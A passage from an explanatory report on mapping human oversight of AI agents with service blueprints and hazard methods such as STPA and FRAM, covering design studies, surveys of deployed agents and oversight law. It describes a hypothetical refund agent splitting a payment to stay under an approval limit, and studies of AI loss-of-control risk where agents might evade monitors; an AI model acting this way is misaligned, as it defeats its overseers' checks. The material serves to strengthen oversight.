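Hollnagel wants managers to leave their desks, find out what shapes the work, and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force people to follow the procedure or endlessly rewrite it to match what they do. For a mapper, this could mean sitting beside the reviewer for a morning and asking why one case got six minutes and the next got thirty seconds. Process mining, which reconstructs work from time-stamped records, can extend these observations to months of cases. Observation answers the objection well, but only temporarily,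 because conditions will have changed again by next year.

### What the supervisor can see

The line of visibility is drawn around what the customer can see, so the reviewer and nearly everything the reviewer needs to know about fall below it. In the shop, the reviewer can see the agent's summary more easily than the original order, which is on another screen. The blueprint places both backstage and does not show this difference.

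Bitner and colleagues' guide offers a way round this by allowing a blueprint to follow an internal customer, someone inside the organisation who depends on other people's work. The mapper can draw a second blueprint with the reviewer in the customer row. The physical evidence row then lists what appears on the reviewer's screen, and the line of visibility separates this from what the agent did out of the reviewer's sight. The second blueprint would show that the reviewer judges the agent mostly by the agent's own account, but someone would still have to find out separately what the reviewer notices.

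### Agents that choose their own steps

A blueprint assumes that a service's steps have an order. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, point out that agents built on large language models can behave differently when given the same input. They reconstruct an agent's routes from records of its runs and use a language model to help separate variation that developers intended from unintended variation.

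The order of steps matters because a check drawn between two steps works only if the agent reaches it. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor to approve any refund over $500, and a customer wants $900 back for two broken lamps. The blueprint shows the agent working out the total, the supervisor approving it and the agent paying. On another day, the agent refunds each lamp separately, at $450. Each refund is under the limit, so the agent breaks no rule and the supervisor never reviews the payments.

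One response is to leave the agent's route blank and show only the actions that affect something outside the agent, such as paying money, messaging a customer or closing an account. Each check is then attached to an action rather than to a step in a sequence. In the shop, the approval rule would apply to the payment tool and add up all payments on the same order, so the second $450 would trigger it.

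This works well for a refund agent, which may have only five or six tools, but less well for an agent with free use of a computer and a web browser, because nobody can list in advance every important action it might take.

### When a machine takes over a step

A diagram can also stay correct while the work inside one of its boxes changes. When the shop introduced its agent, the box "decide refund" moved from an employee's row to the agent's and kept the same arrows in and out, so the change looks like a simple substitution. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum argue that replacing one component with another may change the ethics and politics of a system even when both serve the same purpose.

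An analyst using their handoff model examines five elements: the system's function, its components, where the components connect, how they act on each other, and what triggered the change. The function covers both what the system does and how it does it.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, applied the model to the US Census Bureau. The Bureau must by law keep people's answers confidential, so it alters the data before publishing them. In earlier censuses, its statisticians swapped some records and suppressed others. For 2020 the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the statistics and puts a mathematical limit on how much they can reveal about any one person. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon gives more privacy but less accuracy.

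A blueprint would have the same box before and after, "protect confidentiality", between collecting the answers and publishing the tables. Abdu and colleagues found changes in nearly everything else:

| Element | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the expertise | Statisticians | Computer scientists, in a much larger role |
| What they decide | Many particular choices about swapping and suppression | Fewer, more abstract choices, such as the value of epsilon |
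| What protects the data | Secrecy about the method | A mathematical guarantee, which allows the method to be public |
| How anyone knows it works | Bureau experts judge the result afterwards | The guarantee sets the level of protection in advance |
| Which counts stay exact | Several, including the population of each census block | Fewer, and no longer block populations |

Some of this was a gain, since the Bureau could publish its source code for the first time. But demographers and advocates who had understood the old system well enough to engage with it could no longer engage with confidence. Public debate focused on epsilon, although other choices mattered just as much to some groups. For example, the Bureau rejected a request from the National Congress of American Indians to keep certain state-level counts for tribal areas exact.

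The change most relevant to oversight is in how people know the system works. Experts used to assess how well the data were protected, but with differential privacy, a number chosen beforehand replaced much of that assessment. Similarly, once a manager sets a refund agent's confidence threshold at 60%, the threshold determines which refunds get a person's attention, instead of anyone judging which ones need it. Unlike differential privacy, which comes with a proof, the threshold relies on a confidence score that may be wrong.

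The model also draws attention to work missing from the blueprint. For example, the employee who used to decide refunds might have noticed that the same lamp kept arriving broken and told the warehouse. If the agent's designers did not know the employee did this, the agent does not do it, and the blueprint looks complete without it.

The census study is one interpretation of one case, based on public documents, and the technology was not an AI agent. The handoff model also requires comparing a process before and after a change. It would help a shop that is about to replace its refund clerks with an agent, but it would be less useful to one that has always used an agent and wants to know whether its reviewer still reads what they are meant to review.

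### Methods built to find hazards

The fail points on a blueprint are the ones its mapper thought of. Safety engineers have more systematic procedures for identifying what might go wrong. The table compares a blueprint with three of them: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM).

| Method | What the analyst maps | What the analyst asks at a handoff |
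|---|---|---|
| Service blueprint | Each party's steps, in time order | Who acts next, and can the customer see it? |
| FMEA | The parts of the system | How could this part fail, and what would follow? |
| STPA | Who or what controls each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up | Could a command be missing, wrong or badly timed, and why? |
| FRAM | Activities, and what each one depends on | How does this activity normally vary, and what if several vary together? |

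FMEA is the method closest to marking fail points on a blueprint. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects, often estimating how likely each failure is. In the shop, the list would include the agent misreading a photograph, a case getting lost in the queue and the reviewer missing an error. FMEA would be a useful addition because a blueprint might show none of these failures unless someone happened to think of them.

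FMEA's weakness is the assumption that a part behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, identify this assumption as a basic flaw in methods that divide a system into components. In the shop, an analyst who rated the agent's flagging and the reviewer's proper checks separately would expect 40% × 75% = 30% of all errors to be caught, or 15 out of 50, but the shop catches only 6. The calculation omits the reviewer's time. FMEA allows an analyst to list "too many cases" as a way for the reviewer to fail, but an analyst looking for broken parts may not think of it, because nothing in the shop has broken.

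### STPA and the missing feedback

STPA starts from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, pilots kept pressing the brakes longer and harder than necessary. The remedy was to restore the cue, since stronger pedals or better-trained pilots would not have addressed the missing feedback.

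The analysis has four steps: deciding which losses matter, drawing the control structure, looking for commands that could be unsafe, and working out what might cause them. Losses can include more than accidents. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, counts loss of fairness and loss of reputation. The shop's losses could include a refund paid by mistake and a customer wrongly refused.

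The analyst looks for unsafe commands by checking for the four kinds listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013): a necessary command that nobody gives, a command that is itself unsafe, a command given too early or too late, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long. The shop's reviewer might fail to overturn a wrong refund, overturn a correct one, or overturn a wrong one after the money has gone. If the reviewer could pause the agent, someone might also lift the pause before the fault was fixed. But this reviewer cannot pause the agent, which the analyst would discover while drawing the control structure.

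The analyst then asks what would lead someone to give the wrong command or none. In STPA, every controller, human or machine, acts on beliefs about the thing it controls. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes how feedback forms those beliefs. This makes STPA particularly good at exposing silent lapses. The shop's manager controls the reviewer's hours and the agent's flagging rule, and the manager's feedback is a log that would show 100 reviews a day even if the reviewer only glanced at each refund. The manager therefore believes the refunds are under control and has no reason to add hours or change the rule.

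The customer never meets the manager, so an ordinary blueprint of the refund service would probably leave the manager out. Even a blueprint that included the manager would have no standard place for the information the manager relies on. A mapper can borrow this idea from STPA without doing the full analysis, by drawing an extra arrow at each handoff from the check to whoever would need to know if it stopped. If nobody can say what information that arrow represents, the check can stop without anyone noticing.

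Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons with older hazard methods, STPA found everything the other methods found and more, at lower cost. This is encouraging, but Leveson created STPA, and the comparisons included relatives of FMEA but not blueprints.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

Hollnagel's FRAM suits work that has no fixed order. An analyst lists activities without arranging them in a sequence, then describes what each one depends on. The full description covers six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, uses making instant noodles as an example. Pouring the water has a precondition (the lid must be half open) and a control (the fill line), and waiting for the noodles to soften has a time (two to three minutes). Hollnagel notes that if the analyst fills in only the inputs and outputs,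 the result is an ordinary flow chart. The main rows and links of a service blueprint have much the same limitation.

For the activity "to review a flagged refund", the input is a flagged case and the output is a decision. The resource is the reviewer's attention, the control is the refund policy, and the time is the same-day deadline. The analyst then asks how each varies on ordinary days and what happens when the variations coincide.

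Suppose the agent now flags 120 cases instead of 100, a proper check takes seven minutes instead of six because orders have become more complicated, and a new daily meeting takes 15 of the reviewer's 270 minutes. Nobody would report any of these changes as a failure, and none of them alters the blueprint. Together they cut the number of proper checks from 40 to 30, and the share of flagged cases that get one from 40% to 25%. Missed errors can reduce checking further if the same reviewer has to answer customers who complain about them.

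FRAM requires more of the analyst than the other methods do. Hollnagel advises against using his guide without some knowledge of the theory and, ideally, an experienced colleague. The analyst also needs to see how people really work, because filling in the six aspects from a policy document will produce a more elaborate version of work-as-imagined.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

The most useful application to AI so far is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They studied an imaginary but realistic AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent, and based its safeguards on companies' public documents. They decided against FMEA, which they judged less suited to risks that arise from how parts interact, and used STPA, FRAM and STECA, a relative of STPA for examining early descriptions of a system.

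Carlucci and colleagues used STECA to look for duties without an owner. The public documents described a power to pause or restrict the system and a duty to report incidents, but did not say who held either. They named someone who could expand the agent's deployment, but nobody who could shrink it. Carlucci and colleagues note that these people may exist inside the companies. A blueprint could have revealed much the same gap, because the mapper has to put each action in somebody's row.

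The STPA findings were mostly about delay. In one scenario, staff shut down an agent after it has done harm, either because the company's procedure for deciding takes too long or because the warning sits in a queue. A blueprint shows these delays only if someone writes times on it, as Shostack did in her shoeshine blueprint.

FRAM's findings differed most from what a blueprint shows. The human reviewer's decision to accept new code depends on the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and a risk score from a monitoring system. The monitoring happens after the agent's session ends, so the score may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. Over several months, staff might also grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that never caught anything, and leave the review rules alone while the volume of code grows, each a reasonable decision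 that weakens oversight.

In another pattern, the reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with the code. Carlucci and colleagues expect even a careful reviewer to confirm what the agent said it was doing instead of judging the code independently. If they are right, the refund shop has a problem that more reviewing time would not solve, because its reviewer also starts from the agent's summary.

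Carlucci and colleagues argue well for these possibilities but do not claim to have shown that any of them happens. They had no operational data, so they modelled work as imagined, which is a particular problem for FRAM. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology varies little, and the method does not allow for an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn the system differently.

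*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI system and concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that badly timed commands could be especially hard to prevent, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. The same problem occurs on a small scale when a reviewer overturns a refund an hour after the agent paid it.

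None of these studies compares a hazard method with a service blueprint, so this comparison rests on how the methods work and on an invented shop. A proper trial would not be hard to design. Leveson and Thomas describe cases in which analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. Researchers could run a similar test on a service in which an auditor already knows that a human check has stopped. One team would draw a blueprint and another would complete an STPA, and neither team would know about the lapse.

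## Design projects that have used blueprints for AI systems

No such trial appears to exist, but a few design teams have drawn blueprints or journey maps for AI systems and reported how it went. Most of these systems were still in development, so the reports are better evidence of how to design a human check than of whether it lasts.

Published projects of this kind are rare. *How HCI Adopts Service Design* (Lee, Yap and Roto, 2022) reviewed 179 papers on human-computer interaction, published up to 2020, that claimed to use service design. In 47 of them, the phrase meant little more than designing something digital. Among the other 132 papers, 26 used a service blueprint and 26 used a journey map, including 11 that used both. Only 12 papers in the review dealt with AI-related technologies, a category that included blockchains, and only six of those covered backstage work. The review leaves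 out commercial practice and ends before companies widely deployed agents built on language models, so there are probably more projects by now. Because published examples are so scarce, one student's project in the Netherlands deserves a close look.

### The digital scribe

In *Service Blueprinting for Better Collaboration in Human-Centric AI*, Magyari and Secomandi (2023) describe their project with an eight-person Dutch start-up that was developing a digital scribe, software that records a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The start-up had specialists in speech and language software and a former orthopaedic surgeon, but nobody to design the screens, so it hired a graduate student. The start-up began with orthopaedics because those consultations are short, frequent and similar in structure. The scribe is simpler than a refund agent because it only drafts text, but a person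 still has to catch its mistakes.

The designer interviewed six orthopaedic surgeons and two other clinicians, then sat beside two surgeons for whole shifts. The clinicians disliked typing while patients talked. They were proud of their own ways of writing notes, wanted control over what went into the record, and feared that quality would suffer if they relied too heavily on the software.

The designer created two personas, or typical users, from this research. "Balancers" leave some of their notes until after the consultation, while "Multitaskers" write theirs with the patient in the room and allow about ten minutes for each patient. A journey map of the Multitasker's day shows roughly thirty consultations between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The team designed for Multitaskers first because they needed automation most urgently, but these doctors probably also have the least time to check what the software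 writes.

The blueprint began as the technical lead's diagram of the software, which showed the user as a "black box" with inputs and outputs. The designer added detail about the software with the engineers' help, then drew the patient's and clinician's actions above it, partly as storyboards.

| From top to bottom | What the blueprint shows |
|---|---|
| Patient's journey | Arrives at the front desk, sees the clinician, and can listen to the recording afterwards |
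| Clinician's journey | Sees the patient and enters the notes in the health record |
| Clinician's actions on the screen | Starts and stops the recording; chooses a template; **accepts, rejects or edits suggestions**; copies text for a referral letter; saves the notes |
| *Line of visibility* | |
| Speech and language software | Turns the recording into text and suggests entries for the template |

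The human check, shown in bold, is above the line of visibility because the designer drew the line around what the clinician can see. Much of the check is backstage for the patient, who may see the doctor looking at a screen but cannot tell whether the doctor read each suggestion. The recording would not show what went into the notes either. The clinician may then copy a mistake from the notes into a referral letter to a doctor who never heard the consultation.

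The designer turned this part of the blueprint into an interactive mock-up. The software fills in template fields, which the clinician can click to edit, and a side panel has a searchable transcript. This setup is better than the refund reviewer's because the clinician can check a suggestion against the patient's words without leaving the screen. But saving the notes, like clicking "approve" on a refund, would not show that the clinician had read them.

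Four surgeons tried the mock-up while imagining a consultation and describing aloud what they were doing. They found the prefilled fields useful and liked being able to skip some. They also expected a polished summary "in one click", which is a little worrying because their job would include checking it. Their average ratings for usefulness and ease of use were above 5 out of 6, although Magyari and Secomandi caution that four people are too few for the scores to be representative. The ratings measure the surgeons' opinions of the design, not whether they would notice an error such as "left knee" instead of "right knee". Experiments on people checking AI drafts are more relevant to that question.

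The project ended at the concept stage, before any clinician used the scribe with real patients.

### What the blueprint did for the team

Magyari and Secomandi also studied how the blueprint had affected the team's work by examining meeting notes and drawings and interviewing two of the engineers. They report that the blueprint helped the engineers see how their software connected to a clinician's day.

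In one project, clinicians had said they wanted the software's suggestions to improve as they corrected them. The blueprint showed where those corrections would enter the software, so the engineers could work out what they still needed to build. The company postponed the feature. It would have needed careful design, because a system that learns from accepted suggestions can also learn from those a hurried doctor accepted without reading.

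In the other, the team imagined that a clinician's smartphone microphone had stopped working. They discussed a "support channel" through which clinicians could get help from the company, then realised that the company might not have the skills to run one. They set the idea aside because it would take too long and was outside the project's scope. The project came closest to finding a gap in human support here, when the team noticed that a user might ask for a person and the company would have nobody ready to answer. The gap was hypothetical because the service did not exist yet.

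These episodes are reasonable evidence that a blueprint can start useful conversations. They are weaker evidence of how much the diagram itself contributed, since no second team worked without one, and Magyari and Secomandi acknowledge that user research alone could in theory have taught the engineers the same things. They go beyond what they observed when they advise teams to blueprint early, include people beyond the immediate user, and use the diagram to discuss business strategy. The advice is sensible, but it comes from one small project, and they ask readers to generalise from it with care.

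### Designers in a large company

A larger group of designers reported a similar benefit. *How Experienced Designers of Enterprise Applications Engage AI as a Design Material* (Yildirim, Kass and colleagues, 2022) draws on six workshops, ten hours in total, involving 22 researchers and practitioners. The practitioners worked for a company that builds AI software for business clients. Confidentiality made it impractical to watch them at work, so the findings are based on what they said about their projects and the materials they shared.

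These designers had added a row to their service blueprints that described data's role at each step. An AI research director at the company said that the row "made a huge difference" because data scientists could talk through the process with designers and see where data entered it. The row could also help with oversight if it showed where a reviewer's corrections go. In the refund shop, it would show that the reviewer's overrides change individual refunds but never reach anyone who could fix the agent.

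The workshops also produced an example of how easily a design improvement can change a human check. In one team's tool for classifying financial transactions, the AI at first classified the common ones and workers classified the unusual ones. The designers then realised that the AI could also label many of the unusual transactions correctly, so workers would only have to confirm or correct each label. Workers who used to classify these transactions themselves now judge whether the AI's label looks right, which is easier to do carelessly. Yildirim and colleagues report that the change made the work faster but give no figures for errors before and after.

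Another team had trouble getting careful work from its reviewers, clinical experts (usually nurses) who checked links that an AI system had found between diagnoses and treatments. Data scientists used the approved links to update the system. The team stopped thinking of the reviewers as "coders" and began calling them "AI curators", responsible for training and maintaining the system. The designers reported that this made the job more satisfying and improved what the AI learned, which is promising, though it is their own account.

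### Oversight as a job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at what the checking is like for the person doing it. It does not use blueprints, but its findings help fill in the reviewer's row.

Four workshops each brought together three people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had to oversee an AI system that had graded student answers. They received 82 answers on paper, with the AI's marks and a sample solution, and had 20 minutes to check them, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They read in the instructions that university rules required a human to oversee the grading, and that they should consider different ways of doing so.

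Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. All four groups later concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. One participant blamed the layout of the answers, which looked so much like an ordinary exam that it prompted old grading habits. The groups then discussed more selective approaches, each of which would miss different mistakes.

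| What the overseer does | What the overseer is likely to miss |
|---|---|
| Regrades every answer | Mistakes in the answers not reached in time |
| Looks at zero marks, full marks and unusual answers | Small mistakes in ordinary answers |
| Looks for students who failed because of too few marks | Students who passed because of too many |
| Looks at the easiest or most enjoyable answers | Mistakes in the difficult ones |

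A blueprint would probably show all four as "tutor checks AI grades". The record beside the handoff should state how the reviewer chooses cases, especially when there is no time to check them all. Otherwise, two tutors could follow the same blueprint but protect different students from grading errors.

Many participants disliked the work and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. Some were unsure what they were responsible for. One enjoyed it more when looking for students the AI had wrongly failed, because this seemed worth doing. The finding fits the nurses' story, and it matters for silent lapses because a bored reviewer who sees no point in the task has little reason to keep doing it carefully.

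In a second session, the groups designed better interfaces on paper. Two groups deliberately left out an accept or reject decision for each test and provided only a button to finish the whole task, because they thought individual decisions would lead people back to grading. The surgeons, by contrast, had liked being able to accept or edit the scribe's suggestions. Both preferences make sense, since a surgeon is responsible for every line of a patient's notes, while a tutor overseeing a large batch needs to decide where to look. But a single "finish" button records only one action for 82 answers. A university that adopted it would also need to log which answers the tutor opened, or it could not tell a tutor who carefully chose which answers to check from one who checked none.

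Faas and colleagues drew on these findings and a theory of what makes work satisfying to list twelve points for designers to consider. For example, an interface might show reviewers what difference their corrections made, or put borderline cases in a separate area. Some of the points conflict. One group wanted a cartoon penguin that danced when a good answer appeared, but Faas and colleagues warn that humanlike or animal-like AI may make reviewers more biased as well as making the job more sociable.

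These recommendations still need testing. The participants were students and researchers who did the task once, briefly. Faas and colleagues studied how they approached it and how they felt, not how many wrong marks they found. People who oversee AI every day may have different problems, or may still have the same ones once the work is familiar.

### Practitioner methods from 2026

Working designers have since published methods specifically for agents. *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (Yocco, 2026) proposes mapping an agent's decision points to choose when to show users what it is doing. His follow-up, *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, calls this a "Decision Node Audit" and describes it as finding the moments when the system makes a decision based on probabilities. In the refund shop, judging whether a photograph shows a broken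 lamp would count, but adding up the price of two lamps would not. The resulting list would be a good starting point for deciding where people should check the agent, though the shop would still have to decide who does the checking.

UXmatters' *Journey Mapping for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to mapping oversight. Designers who follow it record which tasks belong to people, when the agent should escalate, and what happens when information is missing. Its example is WoundCare, a product that lets patients send photographs of their wounds through an app. AI agents analyse the images and sensor data, and clinicians review the resulting reports and make the final decisions.

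The article lists overconfident AI among the failures that mapping should help reveal. But its general flow sends a case to a person when the AI's confidence is low, which would not catch a confident mistake. In WoundCare, the clinicians' review offers some protection if they look at the images as well as the AI's reports. The drawbacks of mapping that the article lists include "false confidence if not validated" and the need to update the maps as models change.

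Griffel's method involves front-line teams, which is an advantage. But there is little or no published evidence that these methods, Ajala and Atariani's AI blueprint, or Alfrink's exercise work. WoundCare illustrates how a map might look, but UXmatters reports no comparison of the product with and without one. A team could still reasonably borrow questions from these methods.

### Measuring an effective blueprint

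Some quantitative research on blueprinting has been done, but on hotels rather than AI. In *Service blueprinting effectiveness*, Kostopoulos, Gounaris and Boukis (2012) surveyed 102 hotels to find out what makes the method effective. Attention to the market, a workplace climate that supports good service, and a formal process for designing services all predicted effectiveness. These links were stronger where the service was complex or varied more from one occasion to another. This is mildly encouraging for mapping AI agents, whose work is often complex and varied.

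However, "effectiveness" here means only a manager's opinion of the blueprint. A later study, *How to Reduce the Negative Impact of Customer Non-Compliance* (Kostopoulos, Gounaris and Rizomyliotis, 2014), prints the scale's nine statements. Managers rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that, for instance, the blueprint includes every possible fail point, gives more than one solution for each, and is easy to follow. The refund shop's manager, who sees 100 completed reviews a day, might give the shop's blueprint full marks.

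The 2014 study surveyed one manager from each of 120 Greek hotels and 585 guests in total. Guests who followed staff instructions less closely tended to rate the service lower, but the difference was smaller in hotels whose managers rated their blueprints highly. This may be because a good blueprint helps staff cope when a customer departs from the plan, or because well-run hotels have both better blueprints and more adaptable staff. A survey taken at one time cannot rule out the second explanation.

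The printed figures are also inconsistent. The estimated effect of blueprinting is 0.154 with a standard error of 0.065, which gives a test statistic of about 2.4, but the paper prints 4.1. One of the figures may be a misprint. If the standard error is right, the result is still statistically significant by the usual standard, but much less convincing than the paper suggests. Kostopoulos and colleagues note that there is very little evidence about what blueprinting achieves, and neither survey checked whether a blueprint had helped anyone find a failure.

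### What happens after the design work

The design projects offer better evidence on whether blueprints help people understand a system together and think of improvements than on whether they help find lapses. Both the start-up's engineers and the company's data scientists said that blueprints helped in these ways. Finding a lapse requires someone to return to the service once it is running, and the designers in Yildirim and colleagues' study rarely had the chance. They mostly worked on first versions, seldom took part in the next phase, and were rarely told whether anyone had followed up the ideas they left for later. When a client's own staff took over a system, the designers also lost access to the data they needed to improve how people worked with it.

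The people who know the blueprint best may therefore have moved to other work before anyone stops checking the AI's output. Suppose that six months after the digital scribe went into use, clinicians were changing far fewer of its suggestions. The software might have improved, or the clinicians might have stopped reading the suggestions. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the saved notes with the recordings.

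## What surveys and laws say about who oversees deployed agents

Knowing whether clinicians have stopped checking the scribe's suggestions requires knowing how much checking the clinic expected. For AI agents more generally, the public evidence about what people are supposed to do comes from surveys of the teams that run agents, developers' documents and the law, all of which describe the planned journey.

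### What teams running agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in trials with real users. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 60 respondents reported how many steps their deployed agent could take before a person had to intervene. The limit was at most ten steps in 68% of cases and at most four in 47%. Agents had more freedom when the count included prototypes and research systems, which suggests that teams tighten control before release. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had given their agent a fixed workflow. For example, one agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical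 necessity, then identifies risks. A fixed workflow makes a blueprint easier to draw because a designer can put the steps in order.

The step counts are weaker evidence of oversight than they look, mainly because user input need not involve any checking. In the questionnaire, respondents gave the number of steps an agent could take "until user input is required". An agent that stops at its sixth step to ask a customer for an order number has required user input. So, arguably, has one that reads a message, looks up the order, pays the refund and waits for the next customer. The questionnaire's definition of a user also included other software, but this matters little because only 7.5% of the deployed systems mainly served software.

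Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents rely on "human-in-the-loop" evaluation, based on 23 of the 31 respondents who answered. They asked which methods gave the team confidence in the agent's quality. The human options included expert review, but also crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A company could therefore have selected a human option because testers attacked its agent before launch, even if nobody had looked at an output since.

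The interviews show more clearly what the checking involves. At one company, an agent recommends fixes for computer system faults and engineers carry them out. Some teams have a second AI model score each response. Experts then review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, whereas the refund shop has no such sample.

Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own events and professional networks, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They are pursuing follow-up audits of deployed systems. Audits would help because the respondents were mostly engineers, who may know that a workflow stops for approval without knowing whether the approver reads what they are approving.

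### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check public documents more easily than anonymous survey answers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. Its 45 fields for each agent draw on documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but it doesn't include tests of how the agents behaved.

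| Kind of control | What the index found among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Approving actions | 3 ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments |
| Watching the agent work | 5 offer a mode for watching critical actions live; 10 provide a detailed record of actions |
| Monitoring usage | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
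| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 that run autonomously do not |

Stop controls also differ in scope, which a blueprint could easily omit. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who suspects one bad refund would then have to shut down the entire refund service to stop it, and might reasonably wait for more evidence. A blueprint should therefore show what each control shuts down.

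Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval for actions by default. However, agents triggered automatically, for example by a change in a database, can work in the background without it. Mappers should therefore check settings as well as product documents, because a blueprint based on the default would include an approval that some of a team's agents never request.

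For the index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. They distinguish "none found" from a confirmed "none", so the four agents without a documented stop control may still have one. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition, by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, had already found that developers said much more about what their agents could do than about managing risk.

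Even complete documents would cover only part of the service. HubSpot can document an approval setting, but the business using Breeze decides whether to keep it on and who answers the requests.

### The EU duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

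These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. The law firm Cuatrecasas specifies in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be on the high-risk list, but software that scores job applicants would be.

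A blueprint of a hiring service would show compliance as a named overseer in the backstage row, connected to the software by two arrows. The arrow from the software to the overseer would be labelled with the information it carries, and the arrow back would be labelled "override" or "stop". If there are two overseers, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, the blueprint should also show which of them is accountable.

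A staff rota and a training certificate would show that the employer had assigned an overseer. To find out whether that person provides oversight in practice, the employer could plant a few plainly wrong scores during an ordinary shift, then measure how long the overseer takes to notice and whether pressing "stop" prevents the next rejection letter from going out. This drill tests both articles at once, because a failure could come from the provider's design or the employer's staffing.

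### The UK test of meaningful involvement

UK data protection law focuses on individual decisions. New rules on automated decision-making took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the old rules generally banned the practice, with narrow exceptions, while the new ones are more permissive but require safeguards. The safeguards apply to significant decisions about people, such as refusing credit, if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". They include the rights to contest the decision and to have a person intervene.

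The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, set out what counts as meaningful in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
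- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

The ICO wants these criteria met for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or only typing in the data does not count as involvement, and an employee who looks at a case after the customer complains is too late. A blueprint might show people in all of these roles, and a hasty reader could mistake any of them for the human in the loop.

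Suppose a lender's agent decided 1,000 applications a day and flagged 100 for a reviewer who, like the refund shop's, checked 40 properly and glanced at 60. On the ICO's criteria, at most 40 of the 1,000 decisions would have meaningful human involvement, even though the lender could say that a person reviews every doubtful application. The 60 glances would not count because the reviewer did not consider the relevant data.

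To show compliance, the lender's blueprint would need a review box between the agent's recommendation and the message to the applicant on every path that the lender does not treat as automated. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved. A useful record would show which documents the reviewer opened and that the review ended before the lender sent its decision.

The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less demanding than its list. In the example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This describes a good process, but a manager who approved forty such warnings in a morning might describe the work the same way. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, so the final guidance may differ.

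California's legislature passed SB 947, a bill with a related test for employers, which was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that the bill would ban employers from dismissing or disciplining workers based solely on an automated system's output. An employer relying primarily on such a system would need a human to "corroborate" its output. The word "corroborate" is a little worrying, since it could encourage a reviewer to look for reasons to agree.

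### The right to reach a person

Customer-service laws cover handoffs that the customer requests. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a California Assembly committee analysis, describes the problem as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2026. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that large businesses must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. They must also say when a customer-service representative is a chatbot.

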